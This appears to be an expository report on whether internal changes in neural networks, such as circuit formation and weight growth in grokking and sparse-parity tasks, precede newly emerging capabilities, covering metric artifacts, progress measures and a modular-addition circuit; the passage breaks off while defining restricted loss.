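# Whether internal changes in neural networks come before new capabilities show in behaviour

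## What it means for structure to come before behaviour

During training, a neural network's score on a task can stay flat for thousands of steps and then rise quickly. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12. The network soon got every sum in its training set right, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low until around step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call it grokking when a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Well before its accuracy rose, the network was already changing internally. From about step 1,400, it depended more and more on the components of its eventual solution, by one measure, for some eight thousand steps, while its error on unseen sums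 hardly changed.

Similar observations exist for other networks and other abilities, and they raise the question of whether internal changes regularly come before new capabilities show in behaviour. This matters in practice because people mostly judge a half-trained network by testing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, that those tests give limited assurance about the finished network if an ability can arrive with a little more training. A reliable internal sign of a coming ability would help. Whether one exists depends on what "before" means and on what people take an earlier internal change to prove.

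### Training and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a large arithmetic function with adjustable numbers called weights. At each training step, a program feeds the network some examples, computes a loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss is high when the network gives the right answers low probability. For a single prediction, it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct answer. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step. Researchers who keep checkpoints can later examine the network as it was before it could do the task.

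A behavioural metric is a score, such as accuracy or loss, that depends only on the network's outputs. A plateau is a stretch of training in which such a metric hardly changes.

Many of the networks in this report are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, which its layers update one after another. Components called attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head might move information from the position of a subject to the position of its verb. Other components process each position separately. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are called its activations, and they vary with the input, while the weights within one checkpoint stay the same.

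A circuit is a set of connected parts in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. To find out whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means deleting or overwriting its output, and then check how the network's answers change.

### Measuring a lead

The emergence time of an ability is the training step at which a behavioural metric first crosses a stated threshold and stays above it. A precursor is an internal change that occurs before the emergence time of the ability it is linked to. If the behavioural metric crosses its threshold at step *T* and the precursor crosses its own at step *t*, then

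lead time in steps = *T* − *t*

lead time as a fraction = (*T* − *t*) / *T*

A lead time means little unless the thresholds for both the precursor and the behaviour are given. Suppose a precursor crosses its threshold at step 6,000 and accuracy passes 50% at step 10,000. The lead is 4,000 steps, or 0.4 of the emergence time. If the accuracy threshold is 90% instead, and the same network reaches it at step 12,000, the lead becomes 6,000 steps, or 0.5 of the emergence time.

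The spacing of checkpoints also limits what anyone can measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) saved their language models about once every 43 billion tokens of training text, or roughly 70 times in a run of 3 trillion tokens. A precursor that appeared less than 43 billion tokens before an ability could seem to appear at the same time.

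A quantity can have a long lead without being useful for prediction. One that crosses its threshold in the first hundred steps of every run has a fractional lead close to 1 for any ability that appears late, but it gives no information about which abilities will appear.

Many precursors come from progress measures, a term researchers use in stronger and weaker senses. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) define a progress measure as a single number that depends on the state of training and predicts how long the network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues require the measure to change more smoothly than the behaviour, precede the jump in behaviour, and be causally linked to that jump. Barez and colleagues require only a number computed from the network's internals that changes continuously while a mechanism forms. This weaker definition suits this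 report better because it leaves prediction and causation to be tested in each case.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Before looking for the internal cause of a jump in capability, researchers need to know that there was a jump. Around 2022, several groups reported that large language models had abilities that smaller ones lacked, and that these "emergent abilities" appeared suddenly and unpredictably as models grew. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from how researchers had scored the answers. They compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic also applies to one model at different training steps.

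A grader might give credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. If the network gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of credit is *p* to the tenth power.

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens in ten | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The slope of this curve is 10*p*⁹, so one extra percentage point of per-token probability adds about 0.02 points of accuracy near *p* = 0.5 and about 6.3 points near *p* = 0.95. A network whose per-token probability rises steadily will look stuck for a long time and then seem to improve suddenly. Small test sets make the illusion stronger. At *p* = 0.5 the network gets one answer in 1,024 completely right, so it will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

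Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family of language models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring perfect answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict metric but enlarged the test sets, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. They also produced a jump deliberately, using small image-compressing networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

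Averaging can have a similar effect even when no single answer is scored against a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, gives the example of a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. If scores on the easy questions fall while scores on the hard ones improve, the average stays flat at first and rises later.

The tenth power is only an approximation, because it assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues grant that this assumption is false, and *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that the errors behind successive output tokens are correlated. If mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers are fully correct than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where every answer is either all right or all wrong, accuracy equals *p* and the curve does not bend.

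An internal quantity that follows *p* can cross its threshold long before exact-match accuracy does, so researchers looking for precursors can mistake it for an early sign. But the outputs are improving too, and a researcher who counted correct tokens would see this without looking inside the network. A lead over a thresholded metric is weak evidence until someone has compared the precursor with the most sensitive behavioural metric available. The evidence from the modular-addition network holds up reasonably well, because the network's loss on unseen sums, a continuous quantity, was flat along with its accuracy.

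### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some emergent abilities might be genuine, and later work has found cases that their argument does not cover.

Du and colleagues trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and scored the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start. On the other four, the models stayed at chance until their average loss on training text had fallen to about 2.2. These four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. Chance on MMLU is 25%, because each question has four options. When they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics, the turning point remained.

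One of those metrics was the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities that a model gives to the options and the truth. It fell before the turning point, but no lower than 0.75 until the models' loss reached the threshold. A model that gives each of four options a probability of one quarter gets the same score, since (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. Presumably the models were learning to spread probability more evenly across the options, and had not begun to find the right answers. So a continuous metric can mislead too, by showing smooth improvement in something other than the ability in question.

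As Du and colleagues note, the figure of 2.2 is specific to one training corpus and one tokenisation method. Also, at least part of what looks like a sudden gain in knowledge on MMLU may come from models suddenly learning the answer format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the copies fell into two groups. One stayed near 0% because it never learned to reply in multiple-choice format, and the other reached 25% or more.

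The main finding is that training runs split into a successful cluster and a failing one. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, and tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many model sizes, the runs again split into these two clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token of each answer, so thresholding cannot fully explain the split. They argue that a run's probability of success changes gradually with model size, although each run either has the skill or lacks it. A researcher who trains one model per size will therefore see performance change smoothly or abruptly depending on which seeds they happen to use.

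Zhao and colleagues varied model size and data, not training time, but their result also applies to precursors because a single training run is one draw from a distribution of outcomes. Runs that never gain the ability are a good test of a proposed precursor. If the internal change also appears in those runs, it is a poor predictor of the ability.

Some evidence counts against sharp jumps in capability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a re-analysis of several thousand models from a public leaderboard that found the classic sharp transition on none of twelve benchmarks. Individual runs could still have jumps, because a leaderboard pools models with different seeds, data and designs, and pooling jumps that occur at different points produces a gradual curve. The same smoothing happens within a single run when the metric is broad. Barez and colleagues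 cite a theory that networks learn discrete skills, each perhaps abruptly, while the overall loss falls smoothly because the skills vary in how often they come up in the data. They conclude that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody yet has a general way to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism.

### Four separate claims

Suppose a jump survives the better metrics, and an internal change came ahead of it. People then tend to slide between four claims:

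1. The internal change came before the change in behaviour.
2. The internal change was necessary: without it the ability would not have appeared.
3. The internal change was sufficient: producing it is enough to produce the ability.
4. Someone watching the run could have recognised the change for what it was, before the ability appeared.

Saved checkpoints can show whether an internal change came before a new behaviour, though the answer depends somewhat on the choice of thresholds. That one came before the other is the easiest of the claims to establish but also the weakest, because much changes early in training and most of those changes have nothing to do with any particular ability.

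Showing that a structure is necessary for an ability requires an intervention, and the timing of that intervention matters. Researchers usually ablate a circuit in the finished network. When Nanda and colleagues did this for modular addition, deleting the components that carry the solution reduced performance to chance, while deleting the rest slightly improved it. This shows that the finished network depends on those components but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Testing that requires blocking or delaying the circuit during training and checking whether the ability still appears. Even if it does not, the conclusion is limited, because the network may only need longer to develop the ability another way.

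Researchers can test whether a structure is sufficient for an ability by building it in, or making it form earlier, and checking whether the ability also appears earlier. Modular addition gives some reason not to assume that a structure is sufficient. The circuit for general addition had formed while the network still did badly on unseen sums, and accuracy jumped only as the network lost its memorised solution. The circuit was therefore not enough while the memorised solution still interfered.

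The measure that climbed from step 1,400 depends on knowing which components the final solution uses. Nanda and colleagues learned that by analysing the finished network, so nobody could have computed the measure at step 5,000 of a first run. They also say they could not predict when the jump would come. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically work out a mechanism at the end of training, derive a progress measure from it, and apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Such a signal is retrospective, meaning it is found after the outcome is known. It can be good evidence about whether structure came before behaviour, but a forecast needs a prospective signal, one that researchers fix before they see the outcome.

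An internal quantity might predict an ability without causing it, because both depend on some third thing, just as a falling barometer warns of a storm without bringing it on. A circuit could also be the whole cause of an ability and still be no use for forecasting it, because no one could recognise the circuit until they had seen the finished version.

Even strong evidence for a mechanism may not show whether it formed before the ability it produces. In the monograph on deep-learning theory, Zhao requires that an internal feature or circuit predict the ability, that ablation remove the ability, and that patching, which means copying activations from one run of the network into another, restore it. Zhao also requires a simplified mathematical model that gives the threshold at which the ability appears. But a finished network can pass the ablation and patching tests, and this doesn't show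 that the circuit had to form first.

### What a linear probe can establish

Some claims of early internal change rest on linear probes, whose results are easy to misinterpret. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. For example, to test whether a language model represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the researcher freezes the model, runs many sentences through it, and records the activations *h* at one layer. The researcher then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* such that the sign of *w*·*h* + *b* separates singular from plural. If the classifier works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

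However, the researcher used labels to find *w*, and the procedure does not check whether any later part of the network uses that direction. Activations often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and carry many facts about the input that do not affect the answer. Barez and colleagues recount that work between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a wide range of information present in activations, and they warn that drawing conclusions from its presence requires care.

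Testing whether the network uses the information along *w* requires an intervention. A researcher can subtract from each activation its component along *w* and see whether the outputs change. If they do, the network was probably using that direction. If they do not, the network either did not use the information or had a second copy of it elsewhere.

This difference matters a great deal for claims about precursors. If a probe can extract the right answer from step 5,000 on, but the network itself starts giving that answer only at step 10,000, the lead of 5,000 steps is real. But it shows only when the information became available, and the network may have spent those 5,000 steps without a mechanism to read it. There is also a baseline to subtract, because even a network with random weights passes much of its input along. A probe for some property of the input may therefore do well at step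 zero, before the network has learned anything.

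## Sparse parity: progress that loss and accuracy do not show

Sparse parity is a good first case because little about it is open to interpretation. Researchers know which inputs a solution must use, and for one simplified network they can calculate how the important weights grow, so they don't need to infer anything from a probe.

The input is a string of *n* random bits, each either +1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits at *k* fixed positions, which the learner does not know. It is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

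On this task, a partly correct guess is no more accurate than chance. Suppose the hidden positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. If we multiply its prediction by the label, bits 1 and 2 each appear twice and cancel, which leaves the product of bits 3 and 4. That product is +1 half the time, so the prediction is right half the time, the same as if none of the guessed positions were correct. A learner that tries subsets and checks their accuracy can therefore tell only whether a subset is entirely correct.

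This makes the task hard for any method that learns from noisy averages over data, as gradient descent does in practice. Such methods need on the order of *n*^*k* computation, not much less than trying every subset. Other algorithms can be faster by solving the examples as a system of linear equations, but that approach fails when the labels contain random errors. Barak and colleagues found that their networks could still learn a 3-bit parity over 50 inputs when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, so the networks were presumably not solving linear equations.

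### Evidence against random search

Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with zigzag or sine-shaped responses, small transformers, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. They used 10, 20 or 30 inputs and two to four hidden positions, and drew fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no training set to memorise. They counted a configuration as successful if it reached 100% accuracy in at least 5 of 25 trials at the best of four learning rates. Fifteen main configurations succeeded at every batch size from 1 to 1,024, with three kinds of starting weights and three loss functions. The transformer and the narrowest two-layer networks needed batches of at least 16.

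The number of steps grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*. In most configurations the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. Barak and colleagues give four reasons to doubt the obvious explanation, that training changes the weights at random until it happens to hit the right subset.

- Convergence time depended on *k*, although nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured sparse solutions. The chance that random weights start out near the right answer shrinks exponentially with *n*, which is much faster than 1/*n*^*k*.
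- No run got lucky. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish very early. In a million trials, none finished in far fewer steps than the median.
- Runs that shared starting weights but saw different examples took similar amounts of time. If luck during training were decisive, they should have varied much more.
- For larger *n*, the convergence time began to grow faster than the original power law, which would not happen with an exhaustive random search.

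They also tried much wider networks, up to three million neurons wide. A random search would speed up in proportion to the number of neurons searching in parallel, but convergence times levelled off. None of this evidence required looking inside a network. It makes random search implausible, but explaining what happens instead requires looking at the gradient.

### The signal in the first gradient

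A single ReLU neuron with every weight set to 1 adds up all *n* bits and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. It cannot compute the parity with any choice of weights, but its gradient already contains the hidden positions.

Barak and colleagues use the correlation loss, −*yŷ*, where *y* is the label and *ŷ* is the output. The gradient on weight *i* is then

−E[ *y* · *x*ᵢ · on(*x*) ]

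where E is the average over all inputs and on(*x*) is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. If position *i* is one of the hidden ones, *x*ᵢ cancels the copy of itself inside *y*, which leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. If *i* is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and *y* · *x*ᵢ is a product of *k* + 1 bits. Meanwhile on(*x*) is just a majority vote of the inputs, and a majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones. So the relevant weights get a larger gradient.

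The correlation between a function and a product of input bits is called a Fourier coefficient, and Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two sizes a Fourier gap. When *k* is even and *n* is odd, the relevant gradients are larger by a factor of exactly (*n* − *k*)/(*k* − 1). With 51 inputs and 4 hidden positions, the factor is 15.7. (When *k* is odd, both correlations are zero by symmetry, and the network needs bias terms, which are constants added to each sum, to break the tie.)

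In the same example, though, both gradients are tiny, only about 0.0011 and 0.00007, while the quantity being averaged is 0, +1 or −1 for any single input. It takes about 380,000 examples to reduce the random error of the average to the size of the larger gradient. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly as *n*^(*k*−1).

On this account, the plateau is the time training takes to average out noise. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can pick out the hidden positions in a single step when batches are of order *n*^*k*. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises a related result, in which a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry needs a number of steps proportional to log *n*, given batches of about *n*^(*k*−1). A lead time counted in steps would therefore depend heavily on batch size, so counting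 examples seems fairer when comparing parity runs.

The proof for two-layer networks assumes that every starting weight is +1 or −1, but people usually draw them from a uniform or Gaussian distribution. Barak and colleagues computed the gaps for such weights by brute force with 15 inputs and found them often comparable to the gap for majority. The gap also grew during training in a single sine-shaped neuron, which their theory does not explain.

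For large *k* the signal can become negligible. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that with Gaussian weights the average squared Fourier coefficient is below 6*e*^(−*k*/4). They also showed that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent, with Gaussian noise added at each step, very probably ends with a correlation loss within *e*^(−*k*/18) of zero unless the number of steps or some other parameter is exponentially large in *k*. A perfect network would score −1. These results do not conflict with the experiments. The coefficient is never larger than 1/2, so the bound on its square holds trivially for *k* below 13, and Barak and colleagues used at most 8 hidden positions even in their finer measurements. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) contains a related theorem that, under certain conditions, a network does not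 learn a parity over all or nearly all of the inputs if its initial gradient is poorly aligned with that parity.

A flat loss curve can accompany steady internal progress or none at all. Which one occurs depends on whether the gradient carries a usable signal, and that depends on both the network's design and the task. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) quantifies this trade-off for neurons that each read only a small pool of the inputs. With *k* = 4, making the pools four times smaller strengthens the signal about eightfold but requires about 64 times as many neurons to ensure that suitable pools exist. Something similar to the Fourier gap also appears in transformers. In *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025), the analysis of reinforcement learning on parity relies on a gap between gradient components, which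 leads attention to settle on only the relevant positions.

### A network whose training can be solved exactly

Barak and colleagues designed an architecture called the disjoint-PolyNet to see how the error can stay flat while the weights grow. It splits the inputs into *k* equal blocks, each containing one hidden position. The network computes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the *k* sums together. With the correlation loss, the average gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight. On average, gradient descent changes each block's relevant weight in proportion to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks.

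Suppose that all weights start at 1 and training follows the average gradient in continuous time. The relevant weights then stay equal to each other, and their common value *v* obeys

d*v*/d*t* = *v*^(*k*−1), with *v*(0) = 1.

Dividing by *v*^(*k*−1) and integrating gives, for *k* > 2,

*v* = (1 − (*k* − 2)*t*)^(−1/(*k*−2)).

This goes to infinity at *t* = 1/(*k* − 2). For *k* = 4, *v* = 1/√(1 − *f*), where *f* is the fraction of that time that has passed. The relevant weight has therefore doubled when three-quarters of the time has passed.

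Now suppose each block has 100 inputs. The relevant bit contributes +*v* or −*v* to the block's sum, and the other 99 bits contribute a random total *U*. If |*U*| is smaller than *v*, the sum has the same sign as the relevant bit. If |*U*| is larger, the irrelevant bits decide the sign, and it is as good as a coin flip. One coin flip among the four blocks is enough to make the whole product a coin flip. Writing *a* for the probability that |*U*| is smaller than *v*, the error is

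½(1 − *a*⁴).

At *v* = 2, *a* is only 0.159, because *U* is always odd and so has to be +1 or −1. The fourth power of 0.159 is about 0.0006, and the error is 49.97%.

| Share of the time to success | Relevant weight *v* | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.00% |
| 75% | 2 | 49.97% |
| 93.8% | 4 | 49.5% |
| 97.2% | 6 | 47.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 39.0% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 8.2% |

The error falls below 49% when *v* passes 5, at 96% of the time to success. Barak and colleagues prove a general version of this. For *k* of at least 3, the share of training that remains once the error reaches 49% is at most of order *m*^(1−*k*/2), where *m* is the number of inputs per block. With *k* = 4, that bound is proportional to 1/*m*. In the all-ones example the remaining share is about 4/*m*, so with 10,000 inputs per block the network would spend 99.96% of its training at an error above 49%.

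In this network the growth of *v* is necessary and sufficient for the fall in error, since nothing else changes. Few other precursors have such a clear causal role. The lead time, however, depends heavily on the threshold chosen for *v*. If emergence means an error below 49%, the lead is 22% of the emergence time with a threshold of *v* = 2, and 82% with a threshold of *v* = 1.1. The weight grows smoothly but slowly at first, taking three quarters of the run to double, and then grows much faster.

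The error is also a thresholded metric, since it depends only on the sign of the output. The correlation loss is continuous, and its expected value, −*v*⁴, falls from −1 to −16 by the time *v* has doubled. An exact calculation over all inputs would reveal this change, but a test set of ordinary size would give too noisy an estimate to detect it. The output's standard deviation across inputs is about 10,600 at that point, so even a test on 8,192 examples would measure the loss with a typical error of over 100, much larger than the change of 15.

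In some networks, the error does show early progress. When Barak and colleagues trained two-layer networks whose neurons raise their input to the *k*th power, the plateau disappeared at large widths and batch sizes, and the error fell from the start. ReLU networks kept their plateaus at every batch size tested. Barak and colleagues leave open why the two kinds of network differ.

### Watching the weights without knowing the answer

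In the disjoint-PolyNet, an observer has to know the hidden subset to know which weights to watch. For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues plotted a quantity that avoids this, the largest distance that any single weight has moved since the start of training:

ρ(*t*) = maxᵢ |*w*ᵢ(*t*) − *w*ᵢ(0)|.

The explanation treats each weight as taking a random walk, with the Fourier gap giving the relevant weights a stronger pull in one direction. After *t* steps, a pull of size β has moved a weight by β*t*, while noise of size σ has moved it by about σ√*t*. The pull has therefore moved the weight further than the noise once *t* exceeds (σ/β)². In the paper's plots, ρ rose during the plateau, clearly differently from how it behaved in training on noise, and the loss improved only once the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

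An observer could compute ρ at any point in a first training run, without needing a finished network to analyse. In that respect it is more practical than progress measures that researchers reverse-engineer from a known solution. It could also help identify the hidden subset. Each first-layer weight of a simple network belongs to one input position, so the positions whose weights have moved furthest are natural candidates.

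Barak and colleagues offered ρ as further evidence against random search, and it serves that purpose well, but it is much weaker as a forecast. Random walks also drift away from their starting points, so ρ increases even when there is nothing to learn, and an observer needs a comparison run on random labels to interpret it. The value of ρ does not indicate how much further the weights have to go. Barak and colleagues did not try to characterise how ρ changes over time, and they note that their definition of a progress measure is easy to satisfy. For example, the number of steps taken so far would qualify for a program that checks subsets in a fixed order. In a larger network learning many things at once, a weight that moves steadily could be contributing to any of them.

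Weight movement can also give no warning of a new capability when a network memorises its training data first. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) studied a related task in which a network decides whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). The network fitted a small fixed set of training pairs early, but generalised only after thousands more passes through them. In the four runs they examined, weight movement levelled off early and did not signal the later jump. A measure of the correct rule in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until about the time the test loss improved. Lin and Wang measured the total movement of all weights, whereas Barak and colleagues measured the largest single movement, so this is not quite a test of ρ. Still, memorising the training pairs presumably moved the weights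 a great deal, which would make any movement towards the general rule hard to see.

Lin and Wang did find an earlier sign by disturbing the training. For 500 epochs they raised or lowered weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. They then restored it and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent effect. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, stronger decay began to reliably bring generalisation forward and weaker decay to delay it. On the task with two numbers, this pattern was in place about 4,000 epochs before accuracy reached 90%. They found the same kind of shift in sparse parity with 50 inputs, 3 hidden positions and 550 training examples.

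This is good evidence that the network's state changes during the plateau, but it would be hard to use as an early warning, because measuring how a disturbance affects the time of generalisation requires training until the network generalises. Lin and Wang also selected their runs, keeping for sparse parity only the 24 of 508 that had a long plateau and a single clean rise. A less invasive approach is to track the quality of the network's representations. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) did this for sparse parity and other tasks, and found gradual improvement before generalisation.

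The length of the plateau depends on the training method. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) compares ordinary gradient descent with a version that modifies the hidden layer's gradient before each update, on parities with up to 400 inputs. Ordinary training went through a long plateau, and the modified version nearly removed it. A lead time measured under one optimiser may therefore be a poor guide to the lead time on the same task under another.

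### When partial progress becomes visible

Pure parity is an extreme case, because knowing all but one of the hidden bits helps predict the answer no more than knowing none. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines tree-shaped networks of small multiplication tables learning the parity of all *n* inputs. The loss has no bad local minima that could trap training, so a path downhill always exists. But there is a "halfway" learned state from which every such path is extremely flat, with the loss falling only as the (*n*/2)th power of the distance moved or slower. With 20 inputs, a move of 0.1 would lower the loss by about one part in ten billion. A network in that state has much of the structure it needs but may still never finish learning, so partial structure alone does not guarantee that the ability will follow.

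Training on intermediate steps avoids the problem. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 inputs and 9 hidden positions, in which a small transformer was first trained with written intermediate results, then with one fewer at each stage. Its attention weights gradually concentrated on the hidden positions. Training moved to the next stage only when the loss had fallen far enough, so the internal change came with visible success at each stage.

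Partial progress can also be measured when a parity task has several output bits. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) trained transformers on a task with 12 output bits and counted a block as correct only if every bit was right. The share of correct bits was rising well before block accuracy reached 80%. This is the scoring effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described, and scoring each bit separately makes the rise in block accuracy much less surprising. Parity tasks with a single output bit have no such metric, because the output can't be divided into smaller parts.

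Other ways of combining parities make partial learning visible in the loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes networks that learn many tasks, each built by joining small parities with NAND, an operation whose result is 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. One task's loss paused at almost exactly half a bit after the network had learned one of its two parts, then fell sharply when the network learned the other. Half a bit is expected because the answer must be 1 if the known part is 0, but depends entirely on the missing part if the known part is 1. In a simpler version without such combinations, individual tasks improved abruptly at different times, and the transition in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as that of a typical task.

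## A circuit for modular addition that forms before test accuracy rises

Modular addition is harder to study than sparse parity, where researchers knew before training which inputs a solution had to use. A network could solve modular addition in several ways, and nobody knew in advance which one it would learn. Researchers had to work out how a fully trained network solved the task before they knew what to look for in its earlier checkpoints.

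Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported the behaviour that prompted this work. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about size or order. A network trained on half of the division table fitted that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly changed for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to approach 100%. Its loss on the other half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall.

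The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations, removing another 1% of the data made generalisation take 40% to 50% longer. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training that Power and colleagues tried. They plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a circle, which turned out to be a good clue to the network's solution.

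### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues used addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible input pairs, and trained on 30% of them. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained with a weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so a step is the same as an epoch (one pass through the training data).

The network's method is to turn numbers into angles. Pick a whole number *k*, called a frequency, and place each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Adding 113 to *a* means going round the circle exactly *k* times and ending up in the same place, so addition of angles wraps around just as addition modulo 113 does. The network never handles the angles directly, only their sines and cosines:

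1. The embedding, a learned table with one row of numbers per token, supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply and combine these, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute
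   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*).
   Since cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for a given *c*, this takes only a weighted sum.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results. The total is the candidate's logit, the score that determines its probability.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and here that happens only if *c* is the right answer.

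Take 100 + 30, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 sits at 140° and 30 sits at 258°. Together they make 398°, which is 38° after removing a full turn, and 38° is where 17 sits. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Giving them equal weight, the scores for four candidates are:

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
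|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 17 from 25, because eight steps at that frequency make 112/113 of a turn. The network would need very large weights to give a confident answer from a gap of 0.002. Frequency 35 puts 25 almost opposite 17, and the remaining frequencies lower the scores of other near misses. With all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores above 2.59.

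### Evidence that the network uses this method

Of the 56 distinct frequencies, only six had much weight in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. A sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency and each with a fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variation in the roughly 1.4 million logits across all pairs and candidates. When the researchers replaced the real logits with that formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part of the logits that the formula leaves out had been making the predictions slightly worse.

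The neurons pass their sines and cosines to the output along ten directions, two per key frequency. Blocking those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Blocking everything else instead halved the original loss.

Four more networks, trained from other random seeds, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, which differed from seed to seed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranked the input frequencies of two networks trained modulo 31 and removed the top-ranked ones. It compared the effect with removing the same number at random, in case deleting any frequency would do damage. Both networks relied on a small set of frequencies.

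### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two progress measures to follow the circuit through training. At each checkpoint, they wrote the logits for the whole addition table as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*, then deleted some of the waves and recomputed the loss.

Restricted loss is computed from only the constant term and the cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) waves at the key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do if only the addition circuit contributed to its answers.

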